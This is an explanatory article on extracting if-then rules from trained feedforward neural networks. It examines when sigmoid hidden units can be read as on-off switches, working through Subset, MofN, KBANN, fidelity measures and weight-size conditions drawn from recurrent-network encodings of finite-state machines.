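# Treating sigmoid hidden units as on-off switches when extracting rules from neural networks

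## What does it mean to read a sigmoid unit as a true-or-false rule?

A neural network learns a task by adjusting many numbers, and those numbers do not explain its answers. Rule extraction tries to restate what a trained network does as if-then rules that a person can read. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, dates the first method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s, then interest declined, and it has recently returned.

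A sigmoid hidden unit outputs a number anywhere between 0 and 1. Much of the work on rule extraction simplifies this by treating the unit as a switch, either on or off, so that it can stand for a statement that is either true or false.

### The unit and its threshold

A feedforward network consists of units arranged in layers. Input units hold the data, output units hold the answer, and hidden units sit between them. Numbers travel only from the input layer toward the output layer, over connections that each have a weight.

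For example, in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) trained networks to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. Each sequence was 57 letters long, and each position had four input units, one for each of the letters A, G, T and C. The unit matching the letter was set to 1 and the other three to 0, so all 228 inputs were exactly 0 or 1.

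Every hidden or output unit then does the same small calculation. It multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and compares the sum with a number of its own, the threshold. In a threshold unit the comparison settles everything: the output is exactly 1 if the sum exceeds the threshold and exactly 0 otherwise. A sigmoid unit replaces the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, most often the logistic function:

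a = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(sum − threshold)))

Here a is the unit's output, also called its activation, and s is the slope, which sets how abruptly the curve rises. With s = 1, a sum exactly at the threshold gives 0.5, and sums that exceed it by 1, 2 and 5 give 0.73, 0.88 and 0.993. Values below the threshold mirror these, so a shortfall of 5 gives 0.007. With s = 5, an excess of only 1 gives 0.993. A larger slope makes the curve look more like a step.

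Some networks use the hyperbolic tangent instead, which is the same curve rescaled to run from −1 to +1, with its midpoint at 0. In symbols, tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, where σ is the logistic function. Many papers write the threshold as a "bias" that the unit adds to the sum, so a bias of −3 is a threshold of 3.

### Why training needs a curve and a rule needs a step

A network of threshold units is already a set of rules. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gives a small example that computes exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The single hidden unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives the two inputs with weight 1 and the hidden unit with weight −2. Either input alone gives a sum of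 1, which turns the output on. When both inputs are on, they contribute 2, but the hidden unit subtracts 2, so the sum is 0 and the output stays off.

The network can be written as two rules. The hidden unit, H, is true if I1 and I2 are both true. The output is true if H is false and at least one of I1 and I2 is true. The rules describe the network exactly because these units output only 0 or 1.

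A person can choose the weights of a network this small by hand, but nobody can do that for a network with thousands of them. Backpropagation finds weights by calculating, for each weight, how the network's error would change if that weight moved slightly, and then moving it in the direction that lowers the error. By the chain rule of calculus, this rate of change is a product of several factors, including the steepness of the unit's curve at its current sum. Rumelhart and colleagues point out that a threshold unit's curve is infinitely steep at the threshold and has zero steepness everywhere else, which makes the whole product zero there. A small change to a weight almost never carries the sum across the threshold, so it changes nothing, and the calculation gives no direction for adjusting the weight.

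The logistic function removes the problem. With s = 1, its steepness is a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the output is 0.5, 0.09 when it is 0.9, and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. Training therefore makes the largest changes to the weights of units in the middle of their range, which are "not yet committed to being either on or off", and barely changes the weights of saturated units, which have settled near 0 or 1. Reaching exactly 0 or 1 would take infinitely large weights, so Rumelhart and colleagues typically trained their output units towards 0.1 and 0.9 instead.

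Training produces sigmoid units, but a true-or-false rule describes a threshold unit. To read a trained unit as Boolean, one keeps its weights and threshold and simply assumes that its curve can be treated as a step. Towell and Shavlik's first listed assumption is that units have an activation near one or near zero, and they add that most methods for extracting rules assume the same.

### Taking the network apart, or leaving it shut

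Not every rule-extraction method needs to treat sigmoid units as on-off switches. Decompositional extraction finds a rule for each hidden and output unit, then joins the rules so that the final set runs from the network's inputs to its outputs. The computer scientist Sebastian Thrun wrote that most early approaches worked this way, turning each unit into a rule or a small group of rules with the incoming weights as preconditions. He noted that binary activation values make this easier, and that some approaches used special training or architectures to get them.

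The alternative is to study only the network's answers, without looking inside it. Researchers call such methods "pedagogical", though "black-box" is plainer. Craven and Shavlik introduced a good example, Trepan, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Trepan builds a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the inputs. It first labels each training example with the network's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Then it grows the tree one test at a time. Training examples usually run short further down the tree, so Trepan makes up new inputs that satisfy all the tests leading to that point and runs the network on those too. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test.

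Trepan does not inspect hidden units, so it requires no assumptions about them. Craven and Shavlik note that it would work just as well on a classifier that is not a neural network. The drawback is that the tree does not show what any hidden unit does.

Researchers still use this division. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) and *Bern2Edge* (2026) both sort earlier work by it. *Bern2Edge* gives DeepRED as an example of a decompositional method. DeepRED goes through a deep network layer by layer and describes the hidden layers with decision trees. The Boolean reading applies to decompositional methods.

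### Fidelity and accuracy

Accuracy and fidelity are two measures of how good a set of extracted rules is. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the rules give the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which they give the same answer as the network, right or wrong.

An extracted tree's accuracy can differ from its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the network. On a set of heart-disease records, Craven and Shavlik's networks were 84.5% accurate, and the trees they extracted were 81.8% accurate with 94.1% fidelity. On their promoter data, the networks were 90.6% accurate and the trees 87.6%, but the trees matched the networks only 85.7% of the time. Since there were only two possible answers, the trees must have been right and the networks wrong on between 5 and 6% of the promoter examples.

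Towell and Shavlik saw something similar on a second DNA problem, which was to find the boundaries of the segments that a cell cuts out when it makes a protein. Their best rules agreed with the network on 95% of the training examples it classified correctly, but on only 31% of those it got wrong. This is useful if the goal is a good classifier, but less so if the goal is to understand what the network computes, including its mistakes.

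Fidelity is still the usual measure of extracted rules. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which extracts rules from networks that classify the nodes of a graph, reports fidelity alongside the network's accuracy and the number of rules. On the Cora benchmark, its method reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while a competing method reached 78.6% with 318.

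*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) goes further and argues that fitting rules to a continuous network after training always leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap". That seems too strong if fidelity means matching the network's answers, because both methods in the graph study reached 100% on one synthetic data set. The claim is harder to dispute if fidelity means matching the units' outputs, since treating an output of 0.9 as 1 changes the number even when the answer stays the same.

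### M-of-N rules

The rules often take the M-of-N form, which suits a unit's arithmetic. An M-of-N rule is true when at least M of N listed conditions are true. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, value such rules because they include the cases between OR, where M is 1, and AND, where M equals N. Their example is a majority vote, 2 of (A, B, C), which without the shorthand becomes "A and B, or B and C, or A and C". The saving is modest here, but writing out 5 of 10 conditions the same way takes 252 combinations.

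A unit might compute a rule that is true when at least M of N conditions hold. If all the weights that matter are the same size, the weighted sum depends only on how many of the conditions hold, and the threshold sets how many are enough.

### One unit worked through

Alexander and Mozer show how to set a unit's weights so that it computes a rule that is true when at least M of its N conditions hold. They code each input as +1 for true and −1 for false. Every condition in the rule gets a weight of the same size p, positive for a plain condition and negative for a negated one, and every other input gets a weight of 0. Their bias, rewritten as a threshold, is (2M − N − 1)p.

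If p is 6, the rule "2 of (I1, not I3, I4)" gives a four-input unit weights of 6, 0, −6 and 6, and a threshold of (4 − 3 − 1) × 6 = 0.

An extraction method must work in the other direction, starting from the weights alone. The second input has no effect, so the sum is 6 × I1 − 6 × I3 + 6 × I4. Each true condition adds 6 and each false one subtracts 6. Three true conditions give 18, two give 6, one gives −6 and none gives −18.

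The output here is the hyperbolic tangent with a slope of 1/4, which is equivalent to using a slope of 1 and cutting every weight from 6 to 1.5. With a slope of 1 and weights of 6, the output would always be within about 0.00001 of an end of the range, too close to see any variation. The full truth table has sixteen rows. These are the eight with I2 at −1; the eight with I2 at +1 give the same outputs.

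| I1 | I3 | I4 | Conditions true | Sum | Output | Boolean reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 3 | 18 | 1.000 | true |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 6 | 0.905 | true |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 6 | 0.905 | true |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 2 | 6 | 0.905 | true |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | −6 | −0.905 | false |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −6 | −0.905 | false |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | −6 | −0.905 | false |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −18 | −1.000 | false |

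The last column shows the output cut at 0, the midpoint of its range. It is true in exactly the rows where two or more conditions hold, so the unit's rule is "2 of (I1, not I3, I4)".

The right threshold depends on how the inputs are coded. If false were 0 instead of −1 and the weights and threshold stayed the same, a single true condition would leave the sum at exactly 0, on the threshold. For inputs of 0 and 1, the recipe sets this unit's threshold at 3.

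### Where the exact value matters

The table's output column has four different numbers, but the last column has only two values because the Boolean reading treats 0.905 and 1.000 as the same, and likewise −0.905 and −1.000.

Reading an output unit as a true-or-false rule loses no information that gets used, because no other unit receives its value and only the side of the midpoint it falls on matters. When Towell and Shavlik tested their networks, they counted an example as correct if every output was within 0.5 of its target. On a scale from 0 to 1, this checks only which side of the midpoint each output falls on.

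A hidden unit is different because its output is another unit's input. Suppose the unit in the table feeds a unit in the next layer through a weight of 10. The next unit receives 10.00 from it when three conditions hold and 9.05 when two hold. The extracted rule has a single value for "true", so it implies 10 in both cases. Whether the 0.95 difference matters depends on how close the next unit's sum is to its threshold, and the first unit's rule contains no information about that. For this reason, Alexander and Mozer warn that when p is small, a unit works on the nearly straight middle part of its curve, and it is doubtful that its output is Boolean at all.

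Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network in which a hidden unit's exact output matters. The network had to turn the four inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 into four different outputs, with all the information passing through one hidden unit. After training, that unit's output was 0 for the input 10, about 0.2 for 11, about 0.6 for 00 and 1 for 01, and the later layers turned these four levels into the correct answers. If the unit is treated as a switch, 10 can no longer be told from 11, nor 00 from 01. The full set of extracted rules can then be right on at most two of the four inputs, however carefully the rules for the remaining units are extracted.

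## Why did extraction algorithms need hidden units to be on or off?

Researchers treated hidden units as on or off so that they could find a unit's rules just by adding up weights. This simplification can discard information that the next layer uses.

### From activations to weights

A connection, or link, with a weight of 4 can deliver anything between 0 and 4 if the sending unit can output any value between 0 and 1, but only 0 or 4 if that unit is always fully on or fully off. Towell and Shavlik use this to drop the activations from the formula for a unit's sum, so that only the weights remain. Finding a unit's rules then means finding sets of incoming links whose weights guarantee that the sum exceeds the threshold, whatever the values of the other inputs.

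Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives a small example. A threshold unit has five true-or-false inputs, x1 to x5, with weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. Its threshold is 9. The unit is on in any of these cases:

- x1 and x2 and x3
- x1 and x2 and not x5
- x1 and x3 and not x5

In the second case, x1 and x2 contribute 10, and x5 is off, so it subtracts nothing. The rule leaves x3 and x4 free, but together they add between 0 and 4, so the sum is at least 10 and the unit is on. Without "not x5" the rule would be wrong, because x5 could subtract 4 and bring the sum down to 6.

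The inputs here are 0 or 1, but in a larger network they may be hidden units, and then the rule holds only if the units it names behave like switches. An input that the rule lists as true must contribute its full weight, or close to it. If x1 and x2 were hidden units with outputs of 0.9, they would contribute exactly 9, which does not exceed the threshold. An input that the rule leaves out can take any value between 0 and 1, because the search has already allowed for its worst case, which is always at one end of that range.

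Treating each hidden unit as true or false also lets extraction methods combine the rules for separate units. When a unit's sum exceeds its threshold, the method records the unit as true and uses that value as a condition in rules for the next layer.

The signs of the weights further reduce the number of rules to consider. A rule could require each input to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, which gives 3 to the power n possible rules for n inputs. But an input with a positive weight can only push the sum up, so there is no reason to require it to be false, and the reverse holds for a negative weight. That leaves 2 to the power n rules. For 20 inputs, the number falls from about 3.5 billion to about one million. This reduction works even if units are not simply on or off, because it needs only outputs that are never negative, which the logistic function guarantees.

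### The Subset procedure

Towell and Shavlik wrote a program called Subset that carries out this search directly. It was their own version of what they considered the best published approach, and they used it as a point of comparison for a new method. For each hidden and output unit, Subset does the following:

1. Find sets of positively weighted links whose weights add up to more than the threshold.
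2. For each of these sets, find the smallest sets of negatively weighted links that are strong enough to cancel the excess.
3. Write a rule that makes the unit true when everything in the positive set is true and no cancelling set is entirely true.

On Craven's unit, the first step finds x1 with x2 (10), x1 with x3 (10), and all three together (14). Each pair exceeds the threshold by only 1, so x5, with its weight of −4, can bring the total below it, and both rules need "not x5". All three together exceed the threshold by 5, which is more than x5 can subtract. This gives the same three rules as before.

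Every step treats units as either on or off. The first two steps count each link at its full weight or as zero, and the third turns the unit itself into a true-or-false statement.

Even with this simplification, the search takes a lot of computation, because each extra link doubles the number of possible sets. A common remedy was to limit the number of conditions in a rule. Towell and Shavlik rejected this because one of their DNA problems needed long rules, and even the lowest safe limit could have meant checking more than 100,000 sets. Instead, they capped the number of sets that Subset could collect for each unit, and chose caps that gave about 300 rules per problem. They note that a more accurate copy of the network would usually need many more rules.

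The rules were also repetitive. In one example, the links from B, C and D have the same weight, and the link from E has the same weight with a minus sign. Subset finds five rules, discards one that the others already cover, and returns four. Together, these four are equivalent to "3 of (B, C, D, not E)". This pattern led Towell and Shavlik to search for M-of-N rules directly.

### Saito and Nakano, and Fu

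Towell and Shavlik trace the approach behind Subset to two earlier methods, which differ in how they treat hidden units.

Saito and Nakano published their rule-extraction method in 1988, as part of a medical diagnosis system. Like Subset, it tries combinations of conditions, but according to Craven, it tests each candidate rule by running the whole network. It first sets the inputs that the rule requires to be true to 1 and all the others to 0. It then runs the network again with the inputs that the rule requires to be false also set to 1. If the network reaches the rule's conclusion the first time but not the second, the method accepts the rule.

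This method uses the hidden units' real values throughout, so it does not need them to be on or off. Its errors come from limiting the number of "not" conditions in the search. Suppose the network reaches a conclusion only when x1 is on and x2, x3 and x4 are all off. If the search allows at most two "not" conditions, the method may accept "x1 and not x2 and not x3", which is wrong whenever x4 is on.

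The number of rules was a problem here too. Even when Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions in a rule, they extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs, according to Towell and Shavlik.

*Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) presented an algorithm called KT, which extracts rules for and against a conclusion from networks with one or more layers. Fu tested it on detecting wind shear, a sudden change in wind, with infrared sensors. According to Craven, KT is a decompositional method, so it depends on treating hidden units as on or off. Fu also limited the depth of the search and used steep sigmoids, which make the units behave more like switches.

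### The six steps of MofN

Towell and Shavlik's method, MofN, avoids testing every combination of links by treating links with similar weights as interchangeable. Their 1991 paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrates the method on a unit with seven incoming links, A to G, and a threshold of 10.9.

| Step | What MofN does | Result for the example unit | Uses the Boolean reading? |
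|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cluster | Groups links with similar weights | A, C and F have weights near 6; the other four are near 1 | No |
| 2. Average | Gives every link in a group the same weight | Weights become 6.1 and 1.1 | No |
| 3. Eliminate | Drops groups that do not affect whether the unit is on | The four links with weight 1.1 go | Yes |
| 4. Re-fit | Retrains the thresholds while the weights stay fixed | Not needed here | Yes |
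| 5. Extract | Writes each unit as a weighted count and a threshold | True if 6.1 × (number true among A, C, F) exceeds 10.9 | Yes |
| 6. Simplify | Removes the numbers where possible | 2 of (A, C, F) | Yes |

The third step shows how much the assumption helps. If A, C and F are each 0 or 1, their combined contribution can only be 0, 6.1, 12.2 or 18.3. The four weak links can add at most 4.4. With one strong link on, the sum is at most 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two strong links exceed the threshold on their own. The weak links therefore never change whether the sum passes the threshold, and MofN can drop them.

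If A, C and F could take intermediate values, their contribution could be anything from 0 to 18.3. If it were 9, for instance, the weak links would determine whether the unit came on.

MofN's second test for dropping groups uses the training examples. It removes each group's input in turn and drops the group if the removal never switches the receiving unit between active and inactive. This test uses the incoming units' actual outputs, but it still sorts the receiving unit's output into two states.

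The first three steps change when a unit comes on, and the fourth corrects this by retraining. Towell and Shavlik also make the sigmoid steeper for the retraining.

In the fifth step, each unit becomes a rule. Towell and Shavlik say that these rules exactly re-express the simplified and re-fitted network. This is strictly true only if the network's units output 0 or 1, because counting true conditions gives the wrong sum when a condition is partly true.

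The last step can produce several rules. One of Towell and Shavlik's examples has four links with weight 5.1, from B, C, D and E, three with weight 3.5, from X, Y and Z, and a threshold of 10. The unit is true if any of these holds:

- at least 2 of (B, C, D, E)
- at least 1 of (B, C, D, E) and at least 2 of (X, Y, Z)
- X and Y and Z

If removing the numbers would take more than five rules, MofN leaves the weighted version in place.

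Grouping the links means MofN needs much less computation than Subset. Towell and Shavlik estimate that MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links into a unit, while Subset's grows exponentially.

### Networks that start out as rules

Towell and Shavlik extracted rules from networks built by KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), a program that turns a set of existing rules into a network before training.

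The promoter rules, for example, came from the biological literature. One rule classifies a sequence as a promoter if it has both the right contact sites ("contact") and the right shape ("conformation"). Another requires two particular regions, "minus35" and "minus10", for "contact", and further rules list the letters expected in each region. Towell and Shavlik explain in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* that KBANN turns intermediate conclusions like these into hidden units and final conclusions into output units. It gives the links between them heavy weights and sets the thresholds so that the untrained network gives the same answers as the rules. It then adds links with weights close to zero, so that training can pick up patterns missing from the rules.

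Most hidden units in such a network therefore initially behave much like on-off switches, and each already has a name. Ordinary training starts from small random weights, so the hidden units at first have no names and do not behave like switches.

### Was the assumption restrictive?

Towell and Shavlik (1991) assume that units in a trained KBANN network are always either active, with an output near 1, or inactive, with an output near 0. They also assume that training does not much change what a unit stands for, so its original name still fits. They say that examining trained networks confirmed both assumptions, but they give no figures. They limit the method to KBANN networks because "randomly-configured networks violate its assumptions".

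Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) give a reason for that limit in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, another paper from the same group. They added hidden units that did not come from any rule and started them with random weights near zero. After training, the units built from rules almost always had activations near 0 or 1, but the added units were less likely to. They sometimes had to make the added units' sigmoids steeper during training to push their activations toward 0 or 1.

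By 1993 the claim was broader. Towell and Shavlik wrote that the assumption is "not particularly restrictive", because a slight change to the logistic function can make units approximate step functions. Any sigmoid can be made steeper, but doing so changes the network. Raising the slope from 1 to 5, for example, turns an output of 0.73 into 0.993. If the next layer has learned to work with 0.73, the network may now give a different answer. The assumption is therefore safer for a network trained with a steeper curve, but it may not suit one already trained with a gentler curve.

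Towell and Shavlik name two exceptions to the general practice. One is most methods for extracting fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be true to a degree. The other is a method that Bochereau and Bourgine published in 1990 for a network that learned to make the opening bid in bridge.

*Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) describes the bridge method, in which Bochereau and Bourgine sorted the hidden units into "hard" and "soft" ones and treated only the hard units' outputs as either 0 or 1. The input to one of the soft units depended on the number of points in the hand, which bridge players use to measure its strength. A points total has many possible values, so treating such a unit as a switch would describe it poorly.

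In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun argues that methods that turn each unit into a rule require conditions many ordinary networks do not meet, such as binary activations. In a distributed representation, a meaningful feature corresponds to a pattern across many hidden units, and each unit contributes to several features, so a rule for a single unit has little meaning on its own.

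Thrun argues that requiring networks to be designed for rule extraction would exclude most existing networks, since their designers had rarely considered it. It would also discourage distributed, graded representations, which researchers have often credited with helping networks handle new examples. The first point seems stronger, because someone with a trained network usually wants to understand that network, not a replacement. The second depends on whether graded values improve a network's performance, which Thrun's paper does not test.

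By 1996 Craven, who had worked with Towell and Shavlik on the 1991 study of added units, agreed that the on-off assumption often fails, because hidden units in trained networks often use graded values. Craven adds that the assumption is often poor even for output units. With several possible classes, the predicted class is commonly the one whose output unit is most active. Outputs of 0.4 and 0.3 then give a clear answer, even though both would count as false if read as Boolean values.

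### What the DNA tests measured

Towell and Shavlik tested Subset and MofN on their two DNA problems. The promoter data had 106 examples, half of them promoters. The splice-junction data, on the boundaries of the segments that a cell cuts out, had 3,190 examples, and they used a random 1,000 of these to save computing time. The original rules classified 61% of the splice-junction examples correctly. They classified 50% of the promoter examples correctly, no better than chance, because they rejected every sequence in the promoter data.

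They trained each network on nine tenths of the examples and tested it on the rest, rotating until every example had been in a test set. They repeated the whole procedure ten times. They measured fidelity on the training examples:

| Problem | Method | Overall fidelity | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Promoters | Subset | 87% | 90% | 24% |
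| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Splice junctions | Subset | 86% | 87% | 38% |

The 99% is probably slightly too high, since 98% and 10% cannot average to 99%. Even so, MofN clearly matched the networks better than Subset did, and with far fewer rules. Subset produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions.

MofN's results are weak evidence that hidden units really were on or off, because both methods made that assumption and there was nothing to compare it with. The networks also came from KBANN, which makes them an unusually favourable case. And fidelity compares only final answers, so a hidden unit could output 0.7 without lowering the score, as long as the answer stayed the same.

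The two methods also differed in other ways that affect fidelity. Subset's cap made it leave out rules that a full search would have found. MofN had no such cap, and it retrained its thresholds after simplifying the network. That retraining used a steeper sigmoid, so it may also have corrected some errors from treating graded units as switches. Subset had no similar correction, so some of the gap between the methods could come from treating units as switches, but the figures aren't enough to tell how much.

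MofN's pruning makes its results even harder to interpret. On splice junctions, its rules were slightly more accurate than the networks on new examples, so the rules must have disagreed with the networks on some of those examples.

Towell and Shavlik found a similar effect on the first two MONK's problems, artificial tasks that share 432 possible examples. They started KBANN with deliberately faulty rules, then counted how many training examples it took to get every case right. In all but one of the conditions they plotted, MofN's rules needed fewer examples than the network. They explain that the network had picked up chance patterns through its weak links, and that MofN had removed those links.

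Towell and Shavlik also attribute most of the differences between extracted rules and networks to weak links. Omitting one link with a weight of 0.1 hardly changes a unit's sum, but omitting 40 of them can shift it by 4. Their explanation is plausible for the promoter network, which had about 3,000 links, but they do not break the errors down by cause.

A more direct test would keep every weight and threshold, replace each hidden unit's sigmoid with a step, and count how many of the network's answers change. This would exclude the effects of capped searches, pruning and missing links. Towell and Shavlik did not report this test.

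## When is a sigmoid unit close enough to a switch?

Replacing every hidden sigmoid with a step function and counting the changed answers would directly test whether the units can be treated as on-off switches. In some networks, the weights are large enough to prove by arithmetic alone that no answer can change, so the test is unnecessary. The proof requires each unit's sum to stay far from its threshold, even when the units that feed it output slightly less than 1 or slightly more than 0.

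### How far the sum must be from the threshold

Let e be the largest acceptable error in a unit's output, so that an output of at least 1 − e counts as on and an output of at most e counts as off. From the logistic formula, the output is at least 1 − e when

exp(−s(sum − threshold)) ≤ e / (1 − e)

Taking logarithms and dividing by the slope s gives

sum − threshold ≥ ln((1 − e)/e) / s

The curve is symmetric, so a unit is off to within e when its sum lies at least the same distance below the threshold.

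| Largest error e | Distance needed at s = 1 | Distance needed at s = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.92 |

Cutting the error tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, only about doubles the distance.

Nothing more is needed for a unit whose inputs are all exactly 0 or 1, such as a first-layer unit in the promoter network. Its margin, m, is the smallest distance possible between its sum and the threshold. If m is at least the distance in the table, the unit's output is always within e of 0 or 1. If only the side of the threshold matters, any margin above zero is enough. AIhub's *tell explaining neural networks using logic* (2025) describes a recent method that relies on this. The method assumes inputs of 0 or 1 and looks for the combinations that make the sigmoid's argument positive, so the shape of the curve doesn't matter.

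The margin is easy to find when all the weights are equal, but it can be hard otherwise, because n inputs have 2^n combinations. Even deciding whether some combination lands exactly on the threshold is the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total. No known method solves it in time polynomial in the length of the list. *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Liu, Melkman and Akutsu, 2020) uses the same problem to prove that it is hard to tell whether a threshold network with just two hidden units ever turns on. One can instead use the smallest distance from the threshold over a set of examples, but then the guarantee covers only those examples.

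### When the inputs are slightly off

Units in later layers receive the outputs of other sigmoid units, which are never exactly 0 or 1. If every input is within e of 0 or 1, rounding an input changes its contribution to the unit's weighted sum by at most e times the absolute value of its weight. Rounding all the inputs therefore changes the sum by at most eW, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

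The unit therefore lands on the correct side of its threshold if

m > eW

For the unit's own output to be within e of 0 or 1, the part of the margin that remains after the worst possible error must still cover the distance in the table:

m − eW ≥ ln((1 − e)/e) / s

This saturation condition makes the Boolean reading safe in a deep network. Suppose every hidden unit meets it for the same e, and the network's inputs are exactly 0 or 1. The first hidden layer's outputs are then within e of 0 or 1, so the second layer's are too, and so on through any number of layers. Output units need only m > eW, since no other unit receives their values. Under these conditions, rules that describe each unit as a switch give the network's answer on every possible input of 0s and 1s.

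Any value of e is acceptable if it works for every unit. A smaller e reduces eW but requires a sum further from the threshold. e must be below m/W, because otherwise the error could be as large as the margin.

### A 2-of-3 unit

A unit for "2 of (A, B, C)" could have three weights of 4 and a threshold of 6. With exact inputs, its sum is 0, 4, 8 or 12, so m is 2 and W is 12. No value of e satisfies the saturation condition at a slope of 1, even though the threshold is in the best possible place, halfway between the sums for one and two true conditions.

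A margin of 2 brings the output only to within 0.119 of 0 or 1, even with exact inputs, so e must be at least 0.119. At that value, the error in the sum can reach 1.43, which leaves a margin of only 0.57 when 2 is needed. Raising e increases the shortfall. At e = 1/6, the possible error uses up the whole margin, and a margin of 1.61 is still needed.

Tripling the three weights to 12 and the threshold to 18 raises m to 6 and W to 36. At e = 0.05 the error can reach 1.8, which leaves 4.2, more than the 2.94 needed.

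| e | Distance needed | Margin left with weights of 4 | Margin left with weights of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 1.40 | 4.20 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 1.88 | 5.64 |

The rules can be correct even when the units fail the saturation condition. In a network with a single hidden layer of weight-4 units, the hidden outputs are all within 0.119 of 0 or 1. For an output unit of the same kind, the resulting error in net input is at most 1.43, which is less than the margin of 2, so the unit always falls on the correct side of its threshold and the rules are exact. With a second hidden layer, this is no longer guaranteed, because the error can grow from one layer to the next.

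### The smallest weights that work

The most detailed published conditions of this kind come from work on recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and feed their hidden outputs back in as inputs at the next step. Reading 1,000 symbols is much like passing through 1,000 layers, so a guarantee for strings of any length is in effect a guarantee for networks of any depth.

Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000), in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets*, worked out weights that make a recurrent network of sigmoid units copy a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and moves between them as it reads symbols. Each state has its own hidden unit, which should be on only when the machine is in that state. They divided each unit's output range into a low band, a high band and a forbidden band between them, as designers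 of digital circuits do with voltages. They then looked for the smallest weight, H, that keeps every unit out of the forbidden band in the worst case.

In one of their designs, every link has weight H and every threshold is H/2. If N units can switch a given unit on, m is H/2 and W is N × H, and their condition for keeping off units in the low band is the same as the saturation condition. It turns out to apply to M-of-N rules as well. An M-of-N unit with equal weights and its threshold halfway between M − 1 and M true conditions also has a margin of half a weight and a total weight of N weights. Their results therefore give weights that are large enough for any such unit at a slope of 1, whatever the value of M:

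| Number of conditions, N | Smallest weight that meets the condition | Value of e at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | just over 4 | just under 0.5 |
| 2 | 7.18 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 9.14 | 0.028 |
| 7 | 10.58 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 11.47 | 0.009 |

The 2-of-3 unit thus needs weights of about 8.36. The required weight rises more slowly than the logarithm of N, so even a rule with many conditions does not need enormous weights.

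These figures are slightly conservative, because an input that is on can only fall short of 1 and one that is off can only exceed 0. When two of the 2-of-3 unit's inputs are on, only those two can lower the sum towards the threshold, and when one is on, only the two that are off can raise it. The harmful error is therefore at most two thirds of eW, and weights of 7.18 are enough.

Carrasco and colleagues also give a design without thresholds, in which links that had a weight of 0 get −H instead. A unit's sum is then H or −H rather than H or 0, which doubles the margin. For a machine with ten states, this design needs an H of only 4.86, compared with up to 11.47 in the design with thresholds. Carrasco and colleagues wanted small weights because saturated units learn slowly, which matters if the network will be trained further.

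Omlin and Giles (1994) had earlier proved a similar result in *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, and their analysis covers weights smaller than any in the table. When a unit only passes on its own previous value, with weight H and threshold H/2, its output drifts towards 0.5 from any starting value if H is below 4. If H is above 4, the output settles at either a high value or a low one, but neither is exactly 1 or 0. With H = 6, for example, the high value is about 0.93.

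Omlin and Giles also compared the guaranteed value of H with the value that was enough in practice. For a randomly generated machine with 100 states, the worst-case calculation gave an H of 13.8. In tests on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols each, the network made no mistakes once H passed 6.2. This threshold was almost the same for machines with 10 and 1,000 states. The worst case assumes that many states lead to the same next state, so that a unit collects small leftover signals from many others, but states in the 100-state machine had an average of only 1.5 incoming transitions. When they directed more and more transitions to one state, the H required generally rose, until so many led there that the machine became trivial.

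The safe weight can therefore be about twice what a typical network needs, and a network that fails the condition may still behave perfectly. But no fixed weight is enough for machines of every size. In Omlin and Giles's design, every state unit links to the output unit, so the output unit's W grows with the number of states, and they prove that the weight H must eventually grow without limit.

Carrasco and colleagues chose these weights by formula and say they are not claiming that training would find them. They also say that recurrent networks trained on examples often go wrong on strings longer than those in the training set.

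### Slope and weight size are interchangeable

A logistic unit depends on its slope, weights and threshold only through the product s(sum − threshold). For three inputs this is

(s × w1)x1 + (s × w2)x2 + (s × w3)x3 − s × threshold

Multiplying the slope by 3 therefore has the same effect as multiplying every weight and the threshold by 3. The 2-of-3 unit with weights of 12 and a slope of 1 computes the same function as the one with weights of 4 and a slope of 3. Carrasco and colleagues note that H in their own designs can likewise be read as the slope of every sigmoid instead of as a weight.

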